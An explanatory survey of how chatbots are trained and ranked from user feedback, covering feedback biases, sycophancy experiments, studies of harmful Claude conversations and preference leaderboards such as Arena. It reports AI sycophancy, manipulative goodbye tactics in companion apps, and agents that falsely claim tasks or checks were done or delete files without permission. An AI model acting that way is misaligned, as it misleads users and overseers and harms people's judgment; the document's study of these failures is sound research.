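Version 12's misleading win rate came from a model trained on paid annotators' judgments rather than users' clicks. The paper doesn't make clear whether predictions of users' reactions were also used to train that version. Either way, a reward learned from paid raters can fail when a model is trained too hard to maximize it.

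The team responded with a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. Their results don't support such an exact limit, since versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it on user prompts and were among the most successful releases. The gap between the two win rates may be a better warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. However, a single failure is too little evidence to set a reliable limit on that gap either.

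### Four biases in users' reactions

The team also trained models to predict five user signals: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a written comment, and another message within ten minutes. They found four biases that made these models unsuitable as direct rewards.

One problem is delayed feedback. If someone makes a vague request, a good chatbot may ask what they mean. People often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to that question. A model trained on thumbs therefore learns to give a long answer instead of asking a useful question.

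The team also found an ending bias, much like the one behind Meta AI's goodbyes. People tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks, good wishes and flattery are common, so the model associates the thumbs-up with these pleasantries. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy in ChatGPT, though OpenAI's account didn't mention when in a conversation people clicked.

Another bias arises because the ratio of positive to negative reactions varies with the kind of conversation, such as romantic role-play or image requests. Suppose 90% of reactions are positive in one kind of conversation and 60% in another, with equal numbers of reactions in each. A model that recognized only the kind of conversation and ignored the answer would rank a random positive example above a random negative one 70% of the time, counting ties as half. It would seem moderately accurate even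 though it couldn't tell which of two answers to the same message was better.

The fourth bias comes from the user's earlier mood. Someone who has enjoyed the conversation so far is more likely to approve of the next answer, whatever it contains. The team found that its models relied too much on earlier signs of satisfaction and too little on the answer they were supposed to score.

Side-by-side choices would avoid some of these biases, because both answers share the same topic and the same earlier mood.

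### Why paid annotators kept the main role

Nie and colleagues kept annotators' preferences as the primary reward because user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering. With annotators, the team could choose which conversations to compare, keep the guidelines consistent and remove pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis. The team could also ask annotators to label specific problems, such as needless refusals.

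Annotators were an imperfect standard, though. In one experiment, three of them judged each pair of answers. Trained reward models matched the choice of one annotator, picked at random, only 59% to 62% of the time, little better than the 59% for a model without this training. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy was 71% to 73% with the training and about 67% without it. The labels also went out of date. A preference model trained on data up to September 2024 was right on only 51% of the comparisons in a December batch that annotators made during live chats.

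In the end, the team used two of the five user signals, continuing the conversation and thumbs-up, to help select training examples:

1. Take a prompt from real conversations and generate several answers.
2. Score the answers with the preference model, using the predicted user signals as additional scores.
3. Keep the best answer if its score is high enough, and train the chatbot to imitate it.

This limits how much harm a biased signal can do. The signal can influence which of a few existing answers the chatbot imitates, but training doesn't adjust the chatbot over thousands of rounds to find whatever scores highest. The final selection did not include hearts, which Han and colleagues had chosen for Meta's assistant. The two products attract different conversations, and neither paper compares the signals across both.

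A new model can also pick up stylistic habits from the user conversations it is trained on, regardless of the reward. In one test, the team removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so adding emojis could not directly raise the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute this to the chatbot imitating the style of earlier messages in the conversation. They began cleaning up the training prompts as well as the reward model's data.

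### Engagement and benefit to users

Nie and colleagues describe AI Studio as a place for entertainment, social connection and well-being, but like Chai's researchers, they did not measure whether people were better off. The paid annotators' ratings don't measure this either, because the team asked them which answer was more engaging, not which was better for the user.

Meta has a financial interest in engagement. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* describes leaked guidelines for a feature that lets AI Studio characters restart a conversation. One stated aim was to improve "re-engagement and user retention". Fortune reported in October 2025 that Meta was starting to make AI chats part of its advertising business.

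Other companion apps can increase engagement without making conversations more enjoyable. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent goodbye messages to popular apps and found that 37% of the replies used tactics such as guilt or the promise of a secret to keep the user there. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, driven by anger and curiosity rather than enjoyment.

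Meta's assistant had learned the opposite habit, ending conversations too early, because its reward was based on heart reactions rather than the number of messages. De Freitas and colleagues also found that manipulative replies to goodbyes made people more inclined to quit the app. A one-week test of engagement could therefore favor a chatbot that drives users away over the following months.

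## Who clicks thumbs, and whether approval matches users' interests: evidence from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has published a detailed study of who uses ChatGPT, but there seems to be no such study of who clicks its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. There is better evidence about whether people approve of answers that serve them badly. Researchers at Stanford tested this in experiments, and a team led by Anthropic looked for it in rated conversations with its chatbot, Claude.

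### Data on users and data on clickers

By July 2025, about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT's early users were disproportionately male, but the gap had since narrowed dramatically. Use was growing faster in lower-income countries, and more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53%. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the largest uses were practical guidance (28.3%), writing (28.1%) and looking for information (21.3%).

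These figures describe everyone who uses ChatGPT. They don't show whether men, programmers or Americans click thumbs more often than other people, so we can't use them to determine whose opinions the thumbs record.

The study did use ratings to compare kinds of message. In a passage quoted by National Review, the researchers report that "Asking" messages, in which people want information or advice, get better ratings than "Doing" messages, in which they want the chatbot to carry out a task. Asking was also growing faster, so ChatGPT's approval rate could rise without any change in the model. For example, if 80% of ratings were positive for Asking and 60% for Doing, overall approval would rise from 70% to 72% if Asking's share of ratings grew from 50% to 60%.

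The closest available description of who clicks thumbs comes from a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users, reported in *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024). Of those surveyed, 76% said they had clicked a thumb at least once. This isn't the rate among ChatGPT users in general, because Cooper and Zafiroglu were looking for people who gave feedback and asked about it when screening recruits. Of the 78 respondents who had given no feedback through the site, about a third said they hadn't known they could.

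Of the respondents, 63% were men and more than three quarters were aged 18 to 34. About 41% had seriously used AI or data science tools before trying ChatGPT. People who used ChatGPT daily were more likely to have clicked a thumb, though the association was weak. Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that their sample does not represent ChatGPT's users or the subset who give feedback, and that the number and characteristics of people in either group were not freely available. ChatGPT's users have also changed a lot since 2023.

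Heavy users have more chances to click, so even a weak link between heavy use and clicking can matter. Suppose 20 people each have 30 conversations a month and 80 people each have four. If everyone rates the same share of conversations, the 20 heavy users supply 65% of the ratings. If they are also twice as likely to rate any given conversation, they supply 79%.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how often ChatGPT users click thumbs, or the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down. Published rates for other products vary too widely to be a safe guess for ChatGPT. Messages from Meta's BlenderBot 3 received thumbs about 40 times as often as messages from the later Meta AI assistant received hearts.

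### What a click sends to the company

Users can give more feedback than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In 2023, clicking either one in ChatGPT opened a comment box with checkboxes based on whether the answer was helpful, true and harmless. By May 2024, a thumbs-down opened a list of possible complaints instead. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that users couldn't change a rating after sending it, even if they later learned that the answer was wrong.

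Anthropic also keeps rated Claude conversations for longer than ordinary ones, which it stores for a limited time, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The team therefore used rated conversations to study how conversations had changed over a year. They treat each rating as applying to the whole conversation, which may contain far more about the user's life than the answer that prompted the click. People who realize this may be less willing to rate their most private conversations, although nobody seems to have measured that.

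Companies can use this material for training, and OpenAI has done so since well before the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Cooper and Zafiroglu cite OpenAI's account of how it made GPT-4 less prone to inventing facts than GPT-3.5. It trained reward models partly on answers that ChatGPT users had reported as untrue and partly on extra comparisons it had labeled for the purpose. This is more cautious than rewarding every thumbs-up, because the users' reports concerned a specific fault. Sharma and colleagues discuss what could happen if a company trained on users' thumbs ratings of Claude, but they don't say that Anthropic does.

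### People prefer advice that takes their side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, the Stanford team (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a chatbot endorses a person's actions or self-image rather than a factual claim. They first measured how common it is by giving 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The tests ran between March and August 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the newest models.

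Three experiments with 2,405 American participants then compared answers that took the user's side with answers that didn't. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from the forum and read a single reply. The first also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. In the second, some participants were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had.

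In the third experiment, which was closer to ordinary use, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own life and discussed it with one of two chatbots for eight rounds. Both chatbots were GPT-4o with different hidden instructions, according to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). One treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other treated them as the opposite.

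The table shows the estimated effect of the agreeable answer, compared with the critical one, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Live chat about a real dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
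| Intention to come back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Willingness to repair combines answers to three questions about apologizing, doing something to improve matters, and changing one's own behavior. It was 28%, 21% and 10% lower in the three experiments. When asked to write a message to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

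Participants' stated intention to return was 13% higher after the advice that made them less conciliatory, in both the first experiment and the live chat. They also described the agreeable chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, so many apparently didn't notice that it was taking their side. Telling people that an AI had written the reply lowered their opinion of it but did not weaken its effect on their judgment.

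The preference is fairly modest in any single rating. The paper's confidence interval for quality in the live chat implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If they roughly followed a bell curve, a random rating of the agreeable chatbot would beat a random rating of the critical one about 59% of the time. But a reward model trained on many such ratings would learn the preference, and reinforcement learning would then push the chatbot to be more agreeable in every conversation about a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably happened already, although they did not train a model to test it.

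The researchers asked every participant for a rating, so self-selection can't explain these results. As a result, the experiments also don't show which participants would have clicked a thumb without being asked.

The comparison also lacked a neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to interpret neutral replies as approval. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effects of agreement and criticism, and some of it may come from people becoming more apologetic after a scolding. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, and the critical chatbot condemned users whatever they had done, so some who became less willing to apologize may have had nothing to apologize for. The imagined disputes don't have that problem, since forum members had judged the behavior wrong, though by their own standards.

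The experiments also measured only the user's intentions, and only within minutes of the advice. A person who refuses to apologize may lose a friend or escape a bad friendship. Researchers would need to follow up weeks later to find out which users were worse off and whether they still thought the advice was good.

### Ratings of risky conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for harm in real use. (Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 study of sycophancy in human preference data.) They defined a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about it are false, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because a transcript rarely reveals what happens next, they mostly measured the potential for harm, which they divided into three kinds:

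- a conversation could give someone a distorted picture of reality, for example by confirming that strangers are spying on them
- a person could hand over a moral judgment, such as whether a partner is "toxic"
- a person could hand over a decision or action that depends on their values, such as writing a message to end a relationship

A language model classified 1.5 million Claude conversations. The most common severe case was severe potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

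The team then classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall.

The picture changed when a conversation contained signs that the harm had already happened:

| What the rated conversation contained | Approval compared with the average |
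|---|---|
| Potential for distorted beliefs, judgments or actions | Higher for all three |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a judgment that wasn't their own | Much lower |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Much lower |

Summaries of the conversations suggest why. In one group of about 50 cases, people came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Some ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. Most still believed the theory when the conversation ended, and one typical comment thanked Claude for "saving the day". In another group of about 50, people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had written or coached, and often regretted it at once. They wrote "It wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their own intuition.

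Users can give a thumbs-down for a harm they have noticed, but someone who has accepted a false belief has no reason to complain about it. Regret that comes a month later will usually be missing from both the rating and the transcript. The researchers could see what users did next only if the users mentioned it in the same conversation, so these cases can't show how often such harm occurs.

This evidence comes from real people choosing what to rate, unlike the evidence from Williams and colleagues' simulation. Still, higher approval doesn't prove that users liked the harmful part. They may have enjoyed a long, sympathetic conversation despite it, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The team found similar patterns across subjects, so the choice of topic probably doesn't explain the result. Willingness to click might explain it, if people who feel understood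 are unusually likely to leave a thumbs-up.

The ratings can also be read more favorably. Someone who asks for a ready-made message may only want help with the wording, and "potential" harm often does not occur. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. If so, the thumbs measure what people want quite well, and the disagreement is about whether a chatbot should provide it.

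This weakness is not limited to thumbs feedback. In a separate test on artificial prompts, the team examined a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model sometimes scored the answer with more potential for harm higher than the alternative.

The share of rated conversations with signs of potential harm rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise continued over several months, and the researchers could not attribute it to the new models. Users may have started confiding more, or the mix of users who click thumbs may have changed.

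One of their suggestions is that as models improve, people have fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about. This would raise the share of ratings that concern risky personal conversations, even if there were no more of those conversations than before. Suppose that out of 100 ratings, 40 are complaints about simple errors and 5 concern risky conversations. If better models halve the complaints, 80 ratings remain, and the risky share rises from 5% to 6.3%. Anthropic's researchers had the full conversations but could not tell how much of the trend came from a change in who was clicking.

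### Whether models learn from complaints and praise

User feedback could be a poor guide for personal advice and still help a chatbot improve at other tasks, because someone who asked for a labeled chart, for example, can see whether the labels are there. Research on this question mostly uses people's written replies to chatbot answers, since those logs are public and companies' thumbs data is not. The results conflict, partly because researchers have used the feedback for different purposes.

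Liu and colleagues tried several training methods on the same logs. In the method closest to thumbs feedback, they labeled an answer good if the user had praised it and bad if the user had complained, then trained small models on those labels. In the others, GPT-4o mini, a stronger model, wrote new answers for the small models to imitate. Some of these answers took the user's complaint into account. The table shows results for two models trained on WildChat conversations. MT-Bench has short, hand-written questions, and WildBench has longer, harder ones taken from real use. Higher scores are better on both.

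| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints as good and bad labels | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers that also used the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

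The good and bad labels barely improved Vicuna. They helped Mistral, which started from a much lower level, but copying a stronger model's answers to random requests helped it more and required no feedback. Using the text of the complaint gave the best results on the short questions, but worse results than ignoring the complaint on the long ones.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants. A model trained on complaints learns to guess at unstated wishes, which could make it worse at following clear instructions.

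Don-Yehiya and colleagues instead blame AI judges for undervaluing answers written with feedback. GPT-4 scored both of Liu's tests, so a general bias against such answers can't by itself explain why scores rose on one and fell on the other. But another experiment by Don-Yehiya's team makes the explanation more plausible. They asked a large model to choose between a smaller model's corrected answer and its uncorrected one. It chose correctly 88% of the time on problems it could fix without help, and 72% of the time on problems for which it had needed feedback. If judges are weakest on the problems they find hard, they would undervalue answers written with feedback more on WildBench than on MT-Bench. Human scores for Liu's trained models would help settle this, but neither team collected them.

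The two teams also used feedback of different quality. Liu and colleagues used a language model to find complaints and praise in the logs. When they checked it against conversations they had annotated in full, 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it found 36% of all the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues first removed complaints that seemed to reflect only one user's preference. They then used each remaining complaint to revise the answer it was about, without training a model. A correction that improves one answer may not improve a model trained on it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training but did not test this.

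Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how useful a thumbs-down is on its own. They planted errors in good answers, then asked models to improve the answers with different amounts of help.

| What the model was told | Errors fixed, small model | Errors fixed, large model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the error | 49% | 86% |
| That the answer was wrong | 60% | 90% |
| What the problem was | 66% | 93% |
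| How to fix it | 81% | 96% |

The feedback closest to a thumbs-down was a message saying only that the answer was wrong. It produced about a third of the improvement that full instructions did. Real thumbs-downs would probably help less, because in this experiment there was always an error to find, whereas a real user may click thumbs-down over taste or because the answer is unwelcome.

### How mistaken lessons accumulate

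How often users approve of a failure matters a great deal over repeated rounds of training. On Kongsilp's simulated shopping test, a small model that trained each night only on purchases known to be good raised its average score from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. It had mainly learned to complete the purchase instead of browsing until it ran out of steps.

When a classifier used shoppers' reactions to choose what the model learned from, the first night often determined how the run ended. In seven of 20 such runs, the model learned from at least one failed attempt that night, usually because the shopper had politely thanked it for trying. Six of those seven runs ended with scores between 0 and 3. Twelve of the other 13 runs ended with scores of 28 or higher, and the remaining one, in which the model never learned anything, ended below 28.

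Across 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (a correlation of −0.81). That is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures, which then become its lessons. The first-night comparison is better evidence because all the models began at about the same level.

A large company would train on more than a handful of lessons a night, so one misread reaction would do little damage, but a consistent error would remain. If people regularly thank a chatbot for failures they can't see, training on more of their thanks will only reinforce the failures. In the customer service simulations, customers couldn't see the outcome, and the larger of two models trained on their reactions went from completing 23% of test tasks to 4%.

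Accurate feedback can also make a model worse at some tasks if it comes mostly from one kind of task. In the same customer service test, Kongsilp trained models only on verified successes, about three quarters of which happened to involve airlines. The larger model improved from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on phone support, for which it had no training examples. This result comes from only three runs, and the tests were small. Thumbs may create a similar imbalance, because people react more in some kinds of conversation than in others, as Meta found with hearts.

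The favorable results mostly come from settings in which the user could see and describe what was wrong, and the model used the description to fix that answer. The results are worse when a system has to infer success from approval alone, especially if the user can't check the outcome. This is usually the case with personal advice. Cheng's participants rated the chatbot before they had spoken to the other person in the dispute, and the Claude users who believed in a conspiracy rated the conversation while they still believed in it.

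Kongsilp proposes learning from what people do later, such as returning a purchase or canceling a booking, because politeness affects what people do less than what they say. Shops and airlines have records of those actions, but a chatbot company usually has no record of whether a user apologized to a friend or whether the friend accepted.

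## Leaderboards that record who votes, and Arena as a company, 2025 to 2026

Arena has little information about its voters, so it can't show whether other people would rank the models the same way. Two companies that recruit people for research and AI training have built leaderboards that record who votes. The French government runs an open site that, like Arena, doesn't record this. Arena has become a company valued at $3.1 billion and has started to rank AI agents by how they behave during real tasks.

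### HUMAINE's paid participants

Prolific, which recruits paid participants for research, runs a leaderboard called HUMAINE. According to *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), the company recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain and paid them £9 an hour. It recorded their age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and collected similar numbers of comparisons from each of 22 groups, such as Hispanic Americans and Britons aged 55 or over.

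Participants chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models. They had to complete at least three exchanges before judging. The median conversation had six exchanges, while conversations on Chatbot Arena averaged 1.3. Participants then compared the models on four qualities and picked an overall winner. The dataset holds 119,890 answers to these five questions, or about one full comparison per person, so a few heavy voters can't have decided the result.

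Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among 28 models and did better with older people. Age made the most difference to the rankings. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, was first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over, and in Britain it fell from second to tenth.

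Chance explains some of this movement, because many lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores. But the groups were similar in size, so chance should have affected all three traits about equally, and it can't easily explain why age mattered about twice as much as the other two.

Participants declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner, so knowing who voted helped less on that question. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations seldom test a model's safety, and recommend studying it with conversations designed to test it.

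Prolific has a financial interest in these findings because it sells access to participants with known traits. Petrova and colleagues criticize Chatbot Arena for relying on self-selected voters, but Prolific's participants also chose to sign up. They were paid and could choose any topic, and some may have cared less about the answers than people who open a chatbot because they need something.

### What reweighting can and can't correct

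Because Prolific recorded these traits, it could reweight the results, which means counting each group according to its share of the population instead of its share of the votes. Suppose a site's voters are mostly young:

| | Share of votes | Share of population | Prefer model A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| 35 and over | 20% | 70% | 40% |

The raw votes give A a win rate of 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. Weighting the groups by their shares of the population gives 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46%. On Arena's scale, A goes from 42 points ahead to 28 points behind. The earlier example of two voter groups showed the same effect, but the site can now correct for it.

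The correction makes the result less precise. Each older voter in the example counts about nine times as much as a younger one, so 1,000 votes give only about as much precision as 390 votes from a sample that matched the population.

HUMAINE applies the same idea to the strength scores in its version of the Bradley–Terry model:

adjusted strength = θ + (average age effect + average ethnicity effect + average political effect) / √3

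Here θ is a model's general strength. Each effect measures how much better or worse the model does with one group, and the average weights groups using census figures. Because the formula adds the three effects, it assumes that age changes people's tastes by the same amount whatever their ethnicity or politics.

Reweighting corrects only for traits that the site recorded. Suppose that in both age groups above, AI enthusiasts are 20 percentage points more likely than other people to prefer A, and that they make up 75% of the site's voters at every age but 10% of the population. Then 33% of the population prefers A, but reweighting by age still gives 46%, because the older voters on the site are mostly enthusiasts too.

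Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that they did not balance their sample by gender, education or income, and that people outside the United States and Britain may have different preferences. Weighting could not remove the effect of recruiting only people who join a paid research panel, because the sample includes nobody else.

### SEAL Showdown and Scale's contributors

Scale AI, the data-labeling company, launched the SEAL Showdown leaderboard in September 2025. The voters come from Outlier, the platform where Scale's contributors work. Gu (2025), a product manager at Scale, explains in *Introducing SEAL Showdown* that voters get free access to leading models for their own everyday tasks. The app occasionally asks them to compare an answer from the model they are using with one from a rival model, and they can decline. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival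 LMArena* (2025) quotes Gu as saying that voting is unpaid and that contributors see the free access as a perk.

Scale verifies its users, limits each person to one account, and records their country, language, age, education and profession. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), 32.3% of users are in Asia, 25% in North America and 20.4% in Europe. Their median age is 31, and only 7.4% are 55 or over.

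The company also used résumés to classify users' education and found that 88.6% had at least started college. According to the technical report, more than half hold an advanced or professional degree. But the report's "professional" category can include anyone with a bachelor's degree and a professional job, so the real share may be lower.

These records describe the voters far better than anything Arena has published. They show that the voters are much younger and better educated than the general public, although Gu calls the rankings representative. The technical report describes no reweighting by group, but Scale lets readers see separate rankings for different groups.

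GPT-5 Chat led the first overall ranking, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1. Gu reports that ChatGPT led in Europe and among people aged 30 to 50, and tied with Claude for first among younger users. All three, including Gemini, tied for first among people over 50, and in Africa and Oceania.

Some of these ties may only reflect a lack of votes. On the overall leaderboard, models share a rank when their confidence intervals overlap. If the regional rankings follow the same rule, a region with few votes will have wide intervals and more ties. Oceania has 2.1% of the users, so its intervals would be about four times as wide as Asia's if users in both regions vote equally often. Gemini could then tie for first there even if tastes were the same everywhere. The result for people over 50 is more credible because HUMAINE also found that Gemini did better with older participants.

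Style affected the ranking too. After Scale adjusted for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth. Voters tended to prefer slower answers, perhaps because they took the delay as a sign of careful thought.

Recording voters' professions also shows who asks which questions. Scale Labs, the company's research group, found that experts asked 11% of all health questions but about 24% of those about treating serious conditions, such as severe psychiatric disorders. A hospital choosing a chatbot could give those votes more weight.

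Scale has a business stake in the results. OODA Loop's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* notes that Scale had lost notable customers after Meta invested $14.3 billion in it, and that the leaderboard could increase Scale's influence. The first ranking didn't favor Meta, whose Llama 4 Maverick tied for last among 13 entries.

Scale ranks only publicly available models, which rules out the private tests that caused trouble at Arena. It also promises not to give outsiders the votes behind the rankings, or similar data less than 60 days old. Scale can still share older data from similar users, so developers who buy its training data may already be training their models on voters' tastes.

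### compar:IA's open voting

The French site compar:IA, run by the Ministry of Culture and the state's digital agency, opened in October 2024. Anyone can vote without an account, and after each vote the site shows the estimated energy use of the two answers. By February 2026 it had drawn more than 300,000 visitors and 250,000 votes, and 89% of its data was in French. The government wants the site to teach the public about AI and give developers French-language data, which is scarce. The site earns no money from its users and publishes its data under open licenses.

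The team chose not to record age, profession, education or location, which protects privacy and makes it easier to take part. The team acknowledges in *compar:IA* that it therefore cannot compare groups or correct for an unbalanced audience. It treats its leaderboard, which opened in November 2025, as indicative rather than definitive.

Pix, a national program for digital skills, has added the site to its AI course, and the team expects more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026. About a fifth as many people had visited by February. These students could change the rankings, and the team would have no direct record of which votes were theirs. The team is considering optional questions about users' backgrounds.

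The site also lets visitors choose which models to compare. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed 137,293 French battles with a clear winner and found that 19% were between models the visitor had picked. The site hides which model wrote which answer until after the vote, but a visitor who knows the two candidates can guess more easily than a visitor to Arena, which picks the pair itself.

### Arena's paid service and Yupp's closure

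Arena, which gives users free access to many models, became a company in April 2025. That September it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's users. According to Sacra, an investment research firm, the price depends on how many battles, votes and prompts a customer uses.

Arena's annualized revenue was $30 million in January 2026, when investors valued the company at $1.7 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it had reached $100 million by June. Annualized revenue projects recent sales over a full year, so the June figure means about $8.3 million a month. Arena's chief executive acknowledged that the income depends on usage and is not recurring, so it could fall if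 developers run fewer tests. On October 8, Arena announced another $200 million in funding at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

Yupp, a rival to Arena, let people use many models for free and sold AI labs evaluations based on users' activity. IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Yupp attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying labs but never found enough demand. Yupp announced its closure on March 31, 2026.

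### How many votes Arena has collected

Published totals for Arena's votes differ by a factor of eight:

| Source | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 2025 | "tens of millions" of battles |
| LMArena | January 2026 | 50 million votes since May 2025 |
| Constantin | June 2026 | more than 10 million comparisons |
| Sacra | June 2026 | 82 million votes in total |

The January figure comes from LMArena's own funding announcement, *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*. It shows that 10 million is far too low for the vote total, though "more than 10 million" is literally true. Sacra reports 10 million monthly visitors in June 2026, so the lower figure may come from confusing visitors with votes.

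The 82 million figure is plausible. Fifty million votes between May 2025 and early January 2026 works out to 6 to 7 million a month. If voting continued at that rate, the total would have been about 80 to 90 million by late June. The "tens of millions" in the LMArena post refers to battles, which can end without a vote.

These totals combine votes on text, images, video, web search and website building, so each ranking is based on far fewer votes. Sacra also counts 700 million conversations, so at most about 12% produced a vote. Many of the others took place in modes that don't offer voting, but voters are still a self-selected part of Arena's audience.

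### Ranking agents by their behavior

Side-by-side votes work poorly for AI agents, which may spend hours writing software or researching a report, because few people would run the same long task twice to compare the results. In 2026 Arena introduced Agent Mode, in which one randomly chosen model works on the user's task. It also introduced a ranking based on what happens during the work.

According to Arena's help pages, the index had four equally weighted parts in November 2026:

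- **Task completion:** whether the user's last click on an approve or disapprove button was an approval
- **Praise versus complaint:** whether the user wrote more praise than complaints during the task
- **Steerability:** whether the user accepted the agent's next response after correcting it
- **Bash reliability:** how quickly the agent recovered after making a mistake in a computer command

Arena calls its method causal tracing. For each part, the software compares a model's average result with the average across all models. If three models complete 70%, 60% and 50% of their tasks, the average is 60% and the 70% model scores +10. If a fourth model then completes 80%, the average rises to 65% and the 70% model's score drops to +5, even though it works as well as before.

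Random assignment improves on ordinary thumbs feedback because each model gets a similar mix of users and tasks. A model popular with programmers doesn't look better or worse because of who chose it. But users still decide whether to click or comment, so a friendlier agent could score higher without finishing more tasks.

Three of the four parts depend on what users click or write, so users still have most of the influence over the ranking. But they can be wrong about whether the agent succeeded, as the simulated customers were in Kongsilp's experiments. In its account of the method, Arena describes agents that present incomplete work as finished, which it calls "bluffing", and a user who believes the bluff may approve the task.

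The Arena Alignment Index, introduced in October 2026, addresses this problem more directly. It measures how often an agent acts beyond the user's request or permissions, attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts, or claims to have finished a task when it hasn't. The first version compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 scored among the highest. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't, which a record of the session can reveal even if the user never noticed.

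The agent rankings in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered more than a million sessions and 69 models by November 22, with Claude Fable 5.2 well ahead of the rest. Users still choose the agents' tasks, and these users are no better described than Arena's voters.

Votes still determine most of Arena's other leaderboards, including those for text, images and video. Since July 2026 the company has also offered a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy, and automatic scores for models that don't yet have enough votes. In Arena's research, AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than humans preferred those answers, so automatic scores need to be checked against human judgments.

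### Selling evaluations to the companies Arena ranks

TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* captures the main objection to this business in its title. Arena earns money from developers whose sales and funding can depend on their Arena rank, so it might hesitate to enforce a rule against a large customer. Even if Arena treats everyone equally, a developer who buys detailed analysis can learn more about what voters like than one who doesn't.

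Arena answers that visitors' votes decide the rankings and that it treats all models the same. In a January 2026 interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026), co-founder Anastasios Angelopoulos presented independence from the labs as the company's main strength and argued that tens of millions of real votes make it hard to tailor a model to the test. Arena has also published its ranking software.

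Arena has a strong reason to protect its reputation, since a ranking that customers could buy would soon lose its value. There seems to be no documented case of a company paying for a higher score. But published software can't show what paying customers learned, or how many versions of a model they tested before releasing one.

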